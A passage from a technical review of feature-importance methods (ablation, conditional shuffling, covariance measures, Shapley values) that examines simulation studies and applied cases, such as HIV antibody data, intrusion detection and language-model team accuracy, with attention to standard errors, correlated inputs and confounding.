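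*Conditional Feature Importance revisited* also found more power without refitting. In its linear simulation, the most powerful test was conditional shuffling with one draw per row and an interval widened by an amount proportional to 1/n instead of 1/√n. Its non-linear simulation used 50 inputs and the outcome

X₀X₁ (if X₂ > 0) + 2X₃X₄ (if X₂ < 0)

Ablation and conditional shuffling both converged to the population importance of X₀, which is 0.32. For useless inputs, the ablation scores varied more between samples.

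These designs favor conditional shuffling. All the inputs are normally distributed, so the best predictor of each one is a linear function of the others, which a lasso can estimate easily. The outcome in the non-linear simulation is much harder to predict, and ablation requires fitting a model of it twice. If the relationships between inputs were complicated and the outcome were simple to predict, conditional shuffling's advantage would shrink and might reverse.

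### Random forests and other learners

Large parts of the differences between methods come from the fitted models. Verdinelli and Wasserman demonstrate this with a random forest and the outcome

Y = 5W − 2(Z₁ + … + Z₂₀) + noise

All 21 inputs and the noise have variance one, and every pair of inputs has correlation ρ. The population importance of W falls as correlation rises, from 23.3 at ρ = 0.1 to 13.1 at 0.5 and 2.6 at 0.9. Normalised LOCO divides this importance by W's unique variation, so it should stay at 25. Estimates from off-the-shelf random forests were too low, and they moved closer to zero as correlation rose. The same problem occurred in three software packages.

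They attribute the bias to overfitting, and their plots show that the forest's predictions changed too little as W changed. The example is also unusually hard for a method that splits the data on one input at a time. When W rises by one unit, each of the other 20 inputs rises by ρ on average, so the average outcome changes by 5 − 40ρ. At ρ = 0.9 this is −31, although the effect of W itself is +5. A tree has to separate W from all the inputs correlated with it before it can detect the positive effect.

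Their solution is a "residual forest", which fits a linear regression and then a random forest to its residuals. They used it in all their other simulations too. It suits this example, where the outcome is exactly linear, but would help less if the correlated inputs had strongly non-linear effects.

Chamma and colleagues provide more evidence that ablation's performance depends on the learner. Their random forest predicted poorly when the outcome depended on products of inputs, and ablation with that forest had low power. In a separate simulation with 1,000 rows, 50 inputs and a correlation of 0.8, they ran ablation with the same kind of neural network they had used for conditional shuffling. Both methods ranked the inputs well and controlled false positives, although ablation took far longer. The random forest therefore partly explains ablation's weak result in the nine-method comparison.

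The learner can also make every method fail. Zheng and Raskutti simulated an outcome with several interactions, including the product X₆X₇X₈. If the inputs are independent, each of these three has a population importance of 1, which is 100 times the noise variance. Yet ablation, shuffling and the generalised covariance measure all missed most of the relevant inputs. For the main comparison they used boosted trees with the default settings of the R package gbm, which give each tree a single split, and a sum of such trees cannot represent an interaction. A neural network did not solve the problem either, so the tree settings are only part of the explanation.

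### Ablation compared with the covariance measure

Zheng and Raskutti ran these simulations to test their theory that the covariance measure is usually more efficient than the ablation score. Each of the four main designs had 1,000 rows and 20 inputs, eight of them relevant. The two methods performed similarly when the outcome was linear, with coefficients from 0.01 to 4. When the outcome was a sum of separate non-linear effects, the covariance measure detected more inputs, provided the condition in their theorem held.

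The values below show what each method can detect in principle, assuming that the inputs in the non-linear design are independent standard normal variables.

| Term in the outcome | Population importance | Covariance measure |
|---|---|---|
| 5X₇ | 25 | 5 |
| X₆³ | 15 | 3 |
| 3X₅ | 9 | 3 |
| 2X₁² | 8 | 0 |
| 2cos(4X₂) | 2 | 0 |
| sin(X₃) | 0.43 | 0.61 |
| max(0, X₈) | 0.34 | 0.50 |
| exp(X₄/3) | 0.13 | 0.35 |

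The covariance measure is zero for the inputs that rank fourth and fifth by population importance, because their effects are symmetric around zero. It does better than the ablation score on the three weakest inputs, whose effects are mostly increasing. Counting detected inputs gives equal weight to missing an input with importance 8 and missing one with importance 0.13, so an analyst who mainly wants to find the strongest predictors might prefer the ablation score here.

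In another design, the outcome was 1 / (1 + e^(−s)) plus noise, where s is a weighted sum of eight inputs with weights from 0.1 to 6. Both methods found the inputs with large weights and missed those with small ones. When Zheng and Raskutti replaced this rising curve with a bell-shaped one, neither method worked well.

They then tested two designs that break the assumptions of their theory, with 50 repetitions and three learners: boosted trees, a neural network and a support vector machine. In the first, X₂ had no effect, but its correlation with the relevant input X₁ ranged from 0 to 0.9. The covariance measure detected X₁ at every correlation. The ablation score was more sensitive to the correlation and produced more false discoveries. Every irrelevant input in this design has a population importance of zero, so the false discoveries must come from the fitted models or the test.

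Neither method reliably detected X₃ and X₄, which affected the outcome only through 0.05(X₃X₄² + X₄X₃²). The effect was too weak to detect reliably at this sample size. Even with ideal predictions and all 1,000 rows used for testing, X₃'s population importance would be only about 1.6 standard errors from zero, and its covariance measure about 1.5. The failure is therefore not evidence that either method cannot detect interactions.

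In the other design, the inputs had heavy-tailed distributions, in which extreme values are more common than under a normal distribution. The covariance measure again found more of the relevant inputs than ablation did, with fewer false discoveries. Ablation improved as the distributions approached the normal. It may have done worse partly because its score uses squared errors, which give rare extreme rows a large influence.

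The gap narrowed with 500 inputs, 40 of them relevant. The covariance measure was slightly better than ablation when the outcome was linear and about equal when it was not. The lasso, which assumes the correct form for the linear outcome, did best there. The covariance measure also takes more computation, and ablation took about half as long in the non-linear design with 20 inputs.

### Correcting for correlation in practice

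Besides the random-forest example, Verdinelli and Wasserman ran four simulations to compare the ordinary ablation score with normalised LOCO, decorrelated LOCO and Shapley values. In each, W is the input of interest and the noise has variance one.

- **Linear:** the outcome is 5W plus noise, and one of nine other inputs has correlation ρ with W.
- **Cosine:** the inputs are the same, but the outcome is 5cos(W) + 5cos(Z₁) plus noise.
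- **Interaction:** the outcome is 1.5WZ₁ when Z₂ is positive and Z₃Z₄ when it is negative, plus noise. W has correlation ρ with Z₁, and so does Z₃ with Z₄.
- **Curved dependence:** the outcome is 5W plus noise, and Z₁ is 3W² plus noise.

The ordinary score fell as correlation rose, as the theory predicts. In the interaction example, the population importance of W is 1.125(1 − ρ²), which falls from 1.125 to 0.21 as ρ rises from 0 to 0.9, while the normalised value stays at 1.125. Shapley values also changed with correlation, and in the cosine and interaction examples they moved in the opposite direction to LOCO. Normalised LOCO usually did better than the Shapley value.

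Decorrelated LOCO was the least affected by correlation, but it did badly when the dependence between inputs was curved. In that example, Z₁ gives the size of W but not its sign, so the best prediction of W from the other inputs is zero and its unique variation is 1. The ordinary, normalised and decorrelated scores should therefore all equal 25. The decorrelated estimate was far too low because most of the combinations of W and Z₁ that it uses never occur in the data. This result supports the paper's recommendation of normalised LOCO, although the example was chosen to show the weakness of decorrelated LOCO.

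The 90% intervals from the HulC had coverage close to 90% or higher in most cases. These are variability intervals, which do not target the population importance, so good coverage does not rule out bias in the fitted models.

Another simulation removed inputs in groups. W and two other inputs had pairwise correlations of 0.95, and the outcome was 2W²Z₁² plus noise. The ordinary score rose as the group containing W grew, revealing importance that the correlation had hidden. The normalised score was less distorted for the smallest group but did not rise steadily, so it is harder to interpret as the group's contribution.

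### How often scores are negative

In their main results, these studies report bias, coverage, power and false positives, but not how often the ablation score was negative. The score could not be negative in Verdinelli and Wasserman's simulations, because they averaged the squared difference between the two models' predictions. But that version gives even a useless input a positive score whenever those predictions differ.

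In the earlier least-squares example, with 100 training rows and 20 independent inputs, a useless input's score is negative in about 77% of training samples, even with unlimited test rows. One-sided tests don't reveal this, because they fail to reject whether the score is zero or very negative. Ablation can therefore have a low false positive rate and still be clearly biased, and this bias may partly explain its poor power in several of these studies.

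### Agreement between research groups

Thirion co-wrote three of the six papers: the 2023 comparison by Chamma and colleagues, *Conditional Feature Importance revisited* and *Semi-knockoffs*. Their agreement that refitting has low power is therefore weaker evidence than three independent results would be. Each of the three also introduces a method that performs well in its own simulations. Zheng and Raskutti worked separately and did not invent the covariance measure, but they chose several designs to illustrate a theorem that favours it.

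Different research groups have nevertheless found that ablation often misses relevant inputs that other tests detect, particularly when inputs are correlated and the sample is no larger than about 1,000 rows. They have also found that the choice of learner affects the results as much as the choice of importance measure does, as Verdinelli and Wasserman and Chamma and colleagues show in different ways with random forests.

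There is much less evidence on coverage. Only Williamson and colleagues focus on the coverage of intervals for population importance, and every relevant input in their simulations had an importance of at least 13.6 percentage points of accuracy. They do not test small but non-zero importance, where the ordinary interval should perform worst.

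## Results on real data and on the behaviour of language models

With real data, nobody knows an input's population importance, so readers have to judge an ablation score by its size, its standard error and the design of the study. Many applied papers leave out the standard error, but readers can often work out how large it could be from the error rates and the number of rows.

### HIV-1 and the antibody VRC01

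Williamson and colleagues applied their method to VRC01, an antibody that blocks infection by many variants of HIV-1. They had data on 611 laboratory viruses made from the blood of infected people. The outcome was whether a low concentration of VRC01 neutralised a virus. The inputs were about 800 features of the virus's outer protein, and they were interested in 13 groups of these features, such as the sites where the antibody binds. They wanted to shorten the list of features for the analysis of two prevention trials.

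The main analysis adds inputs instead of removing them. For each group of inputs, it compares a model that uses only the patient's geographic region with one that also uses that group. When performance was measured by AUC, five groups passed the significance threshold of 0.0038 (0.05 divided by the 13 tests), with p-values from 7 × 10⁻⁹ to 8 × 10⁻⁶.

A p-value from this test gives an approximate interval. The sites where the virus attaches to human cells had the smallest p-value, which puts their estimated importance 5.67 standard errors above zero. The 95% interval therefore runs from about 65% to 135% of the estimate. The antibody's binding sites came second, at 5.65 standard errors, so the p-values don't justify ranking one group above the other.

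A supplementary analysis is closer to an ablation, because it measures what each group adds to all the others. Only the antibody's binding sites passed the threshold for AUC (p = 0.00061), and no group passed it for accuracy. The AUC estimate for the binding sites is 3.23 standard errors from zero, so its 95% interval runs from about 39% to 161% of the estimate.

Correlation probably explains part of the fall from five groups to one. One of the five consists of sites that vary together with the antibody's binding sites, so when either group is removed, the other still contains much of the same information. But the supplementary analysis also used a different outcome, whether the virus resisted every concentration tested, so the two sets of results are not directly comparable.

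Low power is another likely reason. If this analysis also evaluated the full and reduced models on separate halves of the data, each accuracy estimate came from about 305 viruses. With accuracies near 80%, the standard error of the difference would be 3.2 percentage points, and removing a group would have to lower accuracy by almost nine points for that group to pass the threshold. The 12 groups that did not pass could therefore still add useful information. Williamson and colleagues recommend analysing all the groups in the trials, at least as a secondary analysis.

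### A drop of 0.0163 without a standard error

In *When Does Multi-Agent Collaboration Help?*, Zhao, Chen and Su (2026) ran five language models on six benchmarks, alone and in four kinds of team, and recorded whether each final answer was correct. They trained classifiers to predict correctness from 245 features. Most of these features measure entropy, which is high when a model spreads its probability over many possible next words and low when it strongly favours one.

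With all 245 features, accuracy was 85.85% on 44,780 rows. The largest loss from removing a single feature was 0.0163, for the number of tokens (words or parts of words) that the base model produced when it answered without a team. The second largest was 0.0151, for the length of the team's final answer. Zhao and colleagues don't report a standard error for these differences, only that the standard deviation across the five cross-validation folds stayed below 0.02.

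Whether a loss of 0.0163 is noise depends on how much the difference in accuracy between the two models varies across folds, but that figure describes only how much one model's accuracy varies. Suppose the full model's accuracy in the five folds were 0.84, 0.85, 0.86, 0.87 and 0.88, and the reduced model's were exactly 0.016 lower each time. Each model's accuracy would have a standard deviation of about 0.016, but the difference would not vary at all. An upper limit of 0.02 is also very loose. With about 9,000 rows per fold, random sampling alone would give a standard deviation of only 0.004.

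The published accuracies give an upper bound on the paired standard error. When exactly one of the two models is right on a row, the other is wrong, so the share of such rows cannot exceed the sum of the two error rates, which is 14.15% + 15.78% = 29.9%. If the rows were independent, the standard error would be at most 0.0026, and the loss of 0.0163 would be at least 6.3 standard errors from zero.

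But the rows are not independent. A question can appear in up to 25 rows, because each of the five models can work alone or in four kinds of team, so the 44,780 rows may come from only about 1,800 questions. In the extreme case where the difference between the two classifiers is the same in all 25 rows of each question, the standard error could be as large as 0.013, and the loss would be only 1.3 standard errors from zero.

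The reported loss is also the largest of 245 scores. If every feature were useless and the scores were independent with a standard error of 0.006, the largest would average about 0.017. The reported loss could therefore be strong evidence or no evidence, depending on how much rows from the same question have in common. The order of the top two features is even less certain, because they differ by only about 54 rows. A standard error based on one average difference per question would settle both points.

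Another problem is that the base model's token count can identify a question, because it is the same in every row that combines the same model and question. Zhao and colleagues describe folds for their main classifier that balance right and wrong answers but do not keep rows of the same question together. If the ablation used similar folds, a classifier could use the token count to match a test row to training rows of the same question, and base its prediction on whether other teams had solved it. Removing the token count might then lower accuracy even if answer length did not help to predict results on new questions. Other features, such as the base model's total entropy, identify the question just as well, so matching by token count may not explain the loss. Repeating the ablation with all rows of a question in the same fold would show how much of the loss remains.

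### An input the model uses but does not need

*Beyond Detection Accuracy* (Tolay, 2026) uses 39 features to detect attacks in network traffic. One feature, Number, almost separates the two classes on its own, with a median of 10 in normal traffic and 100 in attacks. It also scored by far the highest on the built-in importance measure of XGBoost, a boosted-tree method. This measure depends on how the fitted trees use each feature.

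Tolay then refitted the model without Number on the same five million training rows. The F1 score, which combines the share of attacks the model catches with the share of its alarms that are correct, fell from 0.985597 to 0.985574. This drop of 0.000023 corresponds to about 130 more missed attacks out of 2.9 million, if the number of false alarms stayed the same.

There is no standard error here either, but the error rates give a much more informative limit. Each model is wrong on about 83,000 of the 3.1 million test rows, so there are at most 166,000 rows where one model is right and the other is wrong. If the rows are independent, the 95% interval for the loss in F1 cannot extend beyond about 0.0002. Rows of related network traffic are unlikely to be fully independent, even though Tolay removed exact duplicates, which made up 55% of the valid rows. Still, a loss of one percentage point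 would be plausible only if the standard error were many times larger.

Tolay concludes that XGBoost's performance does not materially depend on the feature Number alone, and the data support this. The data do not show that the original model ignores Number, because several other features also separate normal traffic from attacks well, and the model refitted without Number can use those instead.

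The same study includes an ablation whose sign depends on the test set. Without Number, the F1 of a single decision tree fell by 0.00045 on the natural test set, where 95% of rows are attacks, and rose by 0.00026 on a balanced one. Both results come from the same two fitted trees. The published rates imply the following changes:

| Test set | Missed attacks | False alarms | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
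| Natural | about 2,800 more | about 250 fewer | −0.00045 |
| Balanced | about 160 more | about 250 fewer | +0.00026 |

The tree without Number gives fewer false alarms but misses more attacks. Both test sets have the same benign rows, but the natural one has 18 times as many attacks, so the extra missed attacks outweigh the avoided false alarms only in that set. This is enough to explain the change of sign without noise in the test rows. Whether Number helps or harms this tree depends on how common attacks are where the detector will run.

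Both ablations used one random seed and one sample of training rows. If the test rows are independent, the tree's extra errors on the natural test set are more than six standard errors from zero, so these two trees do differ. But a single decision tree can change a lot when its training data change slightly, so another sample might give a different result. XGBoost also selects rows and columns at random during training, so its difference of 130 missed attacks could easily change with the seed.

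### Redundant features

Removing features one at a time can miss much of a group's importance, as the study of language-model teams shows. Four of its 245 features describe whether the base model answered the question correctly by itself and in the required format. When Zhao and colleagues added these four to the other 241, accuracy rose by 6.7 percentage points for teams of LLaMA models (from 74.5% to 81.2%) and by 10.9 points for teams of Qwen models (from 80.7% to 91.6%). Removing any single feature in the ablation lowered accuracy by at most 1.63 points.

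The comparison is not exact because the two results come from different classifiers, but the size of the gap suggests that the four features can substitute for each other. Two of them, the base model's correctness and accuracy, rank among the top features by other importance measures. A reader who saw only the ablation results would conclude that the base model's token count matters most, and could miss that its success matters far more.

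Zhao and colleagues conclude from the two largest losses that each feature retains some signal that its correlated neighbours lack, but results for two features are not enough to show this for the other 243. When they searched for a smaller set, 25 features gave an accuracy of 86.77%, slightly above the 85.85% for all 245. Part of that advantage may come from choosing the best of many subset sizes on the same folds, but the result is still hard to reconcile with every feature making a useful contribution.

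Some systems contain this kind of redundancy by design. *MODELLENS* (Cai, Mo and colleagues, 2026) predicts which of 47,000 AI models will do best on a new data set, without running any of them. It receives each model's identity, name, description, size and family. A name such as LLaMA-3.1-8B already contains the family and the size, so a small drop in performance after removing the size input would not prove that size is unimportant. To test that, the analyst would have to remove the size from the name and description too.

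The opposite mistake is to judge an input by how well it predicts alone. Cai and colleagues score predicted rankings of models against the true ones, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is no relationship. On 609 new data sets, ranking models by size alone scored 0.059, and the full system scored 0.745. Yet they report that removing the part of the system that learns a general effect of size makes its rankings worse. Size helps mainly in combination with other information, such as the type of task.

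They also removed parts of the training objective. Without the part that predicts each model's performance directly, the score fell from 0.745 to 0.728. They ran three seeds but report only one because the variation was small relative to the gaps between methods. It may be small relative to the gap between their system and its competitors, which is often 0.1 or more, but a difference of 0.017 needs its own standard error. The difference would be 2.1 standard errors from zero if its standard deviation across data sets were 0.2, but only 1.4 if it were 0.3.

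### Is a feature with a negative score harmful?

Gamma-ray detection is a good test of the common inference that a feature is harmful if the model does better without it, because physics predicts which features should help. *Machine Learning for Event Reconstruction in Imaging Atmospheric Cherenkov Telescopes* (Pagliaro and La Barbera, 2026) describes telescopes that photograph the flash of light produced when a particle hits the atmosphere. A classifier must separate the gamma rays from cosmic rays, which are hundreds to thousands of times more common. Its inputs include the image's length, width, brightness and concentration of light.

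Gamma rays tend to produce narrower images, so width is informative, but it could still have a negative ablation score. Concentration also tends to be higher for gamma rays, so width may vary little independently of concentration, and the noise from estimating its effect could outweigh the benefit of including it. The score could also be negative by chance. If a test set had 100,000 events and only one in a thousand were a gamma ray, the detection rate for gamma rays would depend on about 100 events. At a rate of 90%, its standard error would be three percentage points for each model, before accounting for the pairing between models.

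An analyst can tell these explanations apart with a few more fits:

- Repeat the ablation with several seeds and compute a paired interval. If it includes zero, the negative score may be chance.
- Train on more rows. If the cause is estimation noise, the score should rise towards zero or become positive.
- Replace the feature with random numbers. If the random column has the same negative score, the model is paying the usual cost of an extra column, and the feature itself isn't misleading it.

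A feature can be harmful in a stronger sense if the training and test data come from different populations. Suppose the classifier is trained on simulated images, and the simulation makes gamma-ray images too narrow. The classifier would then reject real gamma rays whose images are wider than the simulated ones, and more simulated data would not help. The proof that removing an input never improves an ideal predictor does not apply here, because even the best classifier for simulated images need not be the best for real ones. Comparing the feature's ablation score on held-out simulations with its score on real data would reveal the problem. If the feature helps on the simulations but hurts on real data, the simulation probably models it incorrectly.

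### Removing pixels and retraining

In 2019, Sara Hooker and co-authors proposed using removal and retraining to test other explanation methods, specifically those that score each pixel of an image by its influence on a classifier. Their test, ROAR ("remove and retrain"), replaces the highest-scoring pixels in every image with a constant colour, retrains the classifier and measures the loss in accuracy. Several popular methods did no better than choosing pixels at random.

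ROAR removes different pixels from each image, so the shape of the removed area can reveal what the image contains. If a method removes a bird-shaped area, the retrained classifier can learn to recognise the bird from the outline, and accuracy can stay high even though the removed pixels were important. In 2022, Rong and co-authors proposed an alternative, ROAD, which fills the gaps with a noisy blend of the surrounding pixels and does not retrain the classifier. Ablation on a table avoids the problem because it deletes the same column from every row.

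### Estimating effects on the behaviour of language models

Zhao and colleagues also estimated how much entropy affects a team's chance of success. They reduced the 245 features to 28, used two algorithms to infer which of these influence which, and then estimated the effects of five entropy measures with three methods. Linear regression gives the change in the probability of success per unit of entropy. The other two methods use propensity scores, which estimate how likely a case is to have high entropy given its other features. One compares cases with similar scores, and the other weights cases to make the high- and low-entropy groups comparable.

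| Entropy measure | Linear regression | Similar propensity scores | Weighting |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base model, average per token | −0.771 | −0.123 | −0.146 |
| Team, total in the first round | 0.000 | −0.007 | +0.056 |
| Final answer, maximum | −0.350 | −0.309 | −0.339 |
| Largest variation within an agent, first round | −0.278 | −0.152 | −0.127 |
| Final answer, change from the base model or between rounds | −0.194 | −0.211 | −0.238 |

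The methods agree most closely on the maximum entropy of the final answer, where high values are associated with a success rate about 30 percentage points lower. They disagree most on the base model's entropy, partly because the regression gives a slope per unit, while the propensity methods compare two groups, presumably high and low entropy. The zero for first-round entropy is also hard to interpret because the slope depends on the units. Total entropy can run into the hundreds, so a slope of 0.0001 would appear as 0.000 in the table but add up to five percentage points over a range of 500.

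The two propensity methods also give estimates of opposite sign for first-round entropy, although the reported p-value is 1.3 × 10⁻¹⁹. The p-value is probably this small because all 44,780 rows are treated as independent. If the 25 rows for each question carried no more information than one row, the same result would have a p-value of about 0.07.

An average near zero could also result from opposite effects cancelling out. In the classifiers' predictions, higher first-round entropy lowers the chance of success on easy mathematics problems, while higher average entropy raises it on problems of medium difficulty. An analyst would learn more from a separate estimate and interval for each benchmark.

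The larger concern is that, after Zhao and colleagues excluded columns that identify the experiment, none of the 28 remaining features directly records the model, the benchmark or the type of team. Qwen models had higher total entropy than LLaMA models and were also more accurate, but within each family higher entropy went with lower accuracy. Hard questions are likely to both raise entropy and lower accuracy. Unless the other features fully account for differences between models and between questions, the estimates partly reflect those differences.

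All five estimates passed three robustness checks, which added a random variable, replaced the entropy measure with random values, and used a random 80% of the rows. Zhao and colleagues take this as evidence that unmeasured confounders do not explain the effects, but the checks cannot establish that. A random variable is unrelated to both entropy and success, so adding one does not show how leaving out question difficulty affects the estimates. The estimates are useful as adjusted associations, but the claim that entropy causes failure needs stronger evidence, such as an experiment that changes entropy while keeping the model and question fixed.

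Double machine learning would not fix a missing confounder, but it is well suited to comparing human and model judges. If people and a language model have rated the same articles, the analyst can use the difference between their ratings as the outcome. Anything about an article that affects both ratings equally then cancels out, and a feature's partial effect measures how the feature changes that difference.

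The effects of rare features remain difficult to estimate. Suppose only 15 of 1,200 articles mention a particular topic, and the unexplained part of the rating gap has a standard deviation of 1. Even with ideal predictions, the standard error of the topic's effect is at least 0.26. An effect of 1 would be 3.8 standard errors from zero, but its ablation score would be only 0.012, or 1.7 standard errors from zero, because the topic is absent from almost every article. The effect estimate still depends almost entirely on those 15 articles, and changing one rating gap by 5 would move it by about a third of a point. With so few cases, the normal approximation behind the interval is also doubtful.

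Testing many topics makes this worse. With 20 topics and six model judges there are 120 effects to test, and about six would be significant at the 5% level even if none were real. Williamson and colleagues corrected for their 13 groups by dividing the significance threshold by 13. Dividing it by 120 here means an estimate must be about 3.5 standard errors from zero to be significant. The topic in this example would usually reach significance only if its true effect were well above 3.5 standard errors, so a non-significant result for a rare topic is weak evidence about whether the judges treat it differently.
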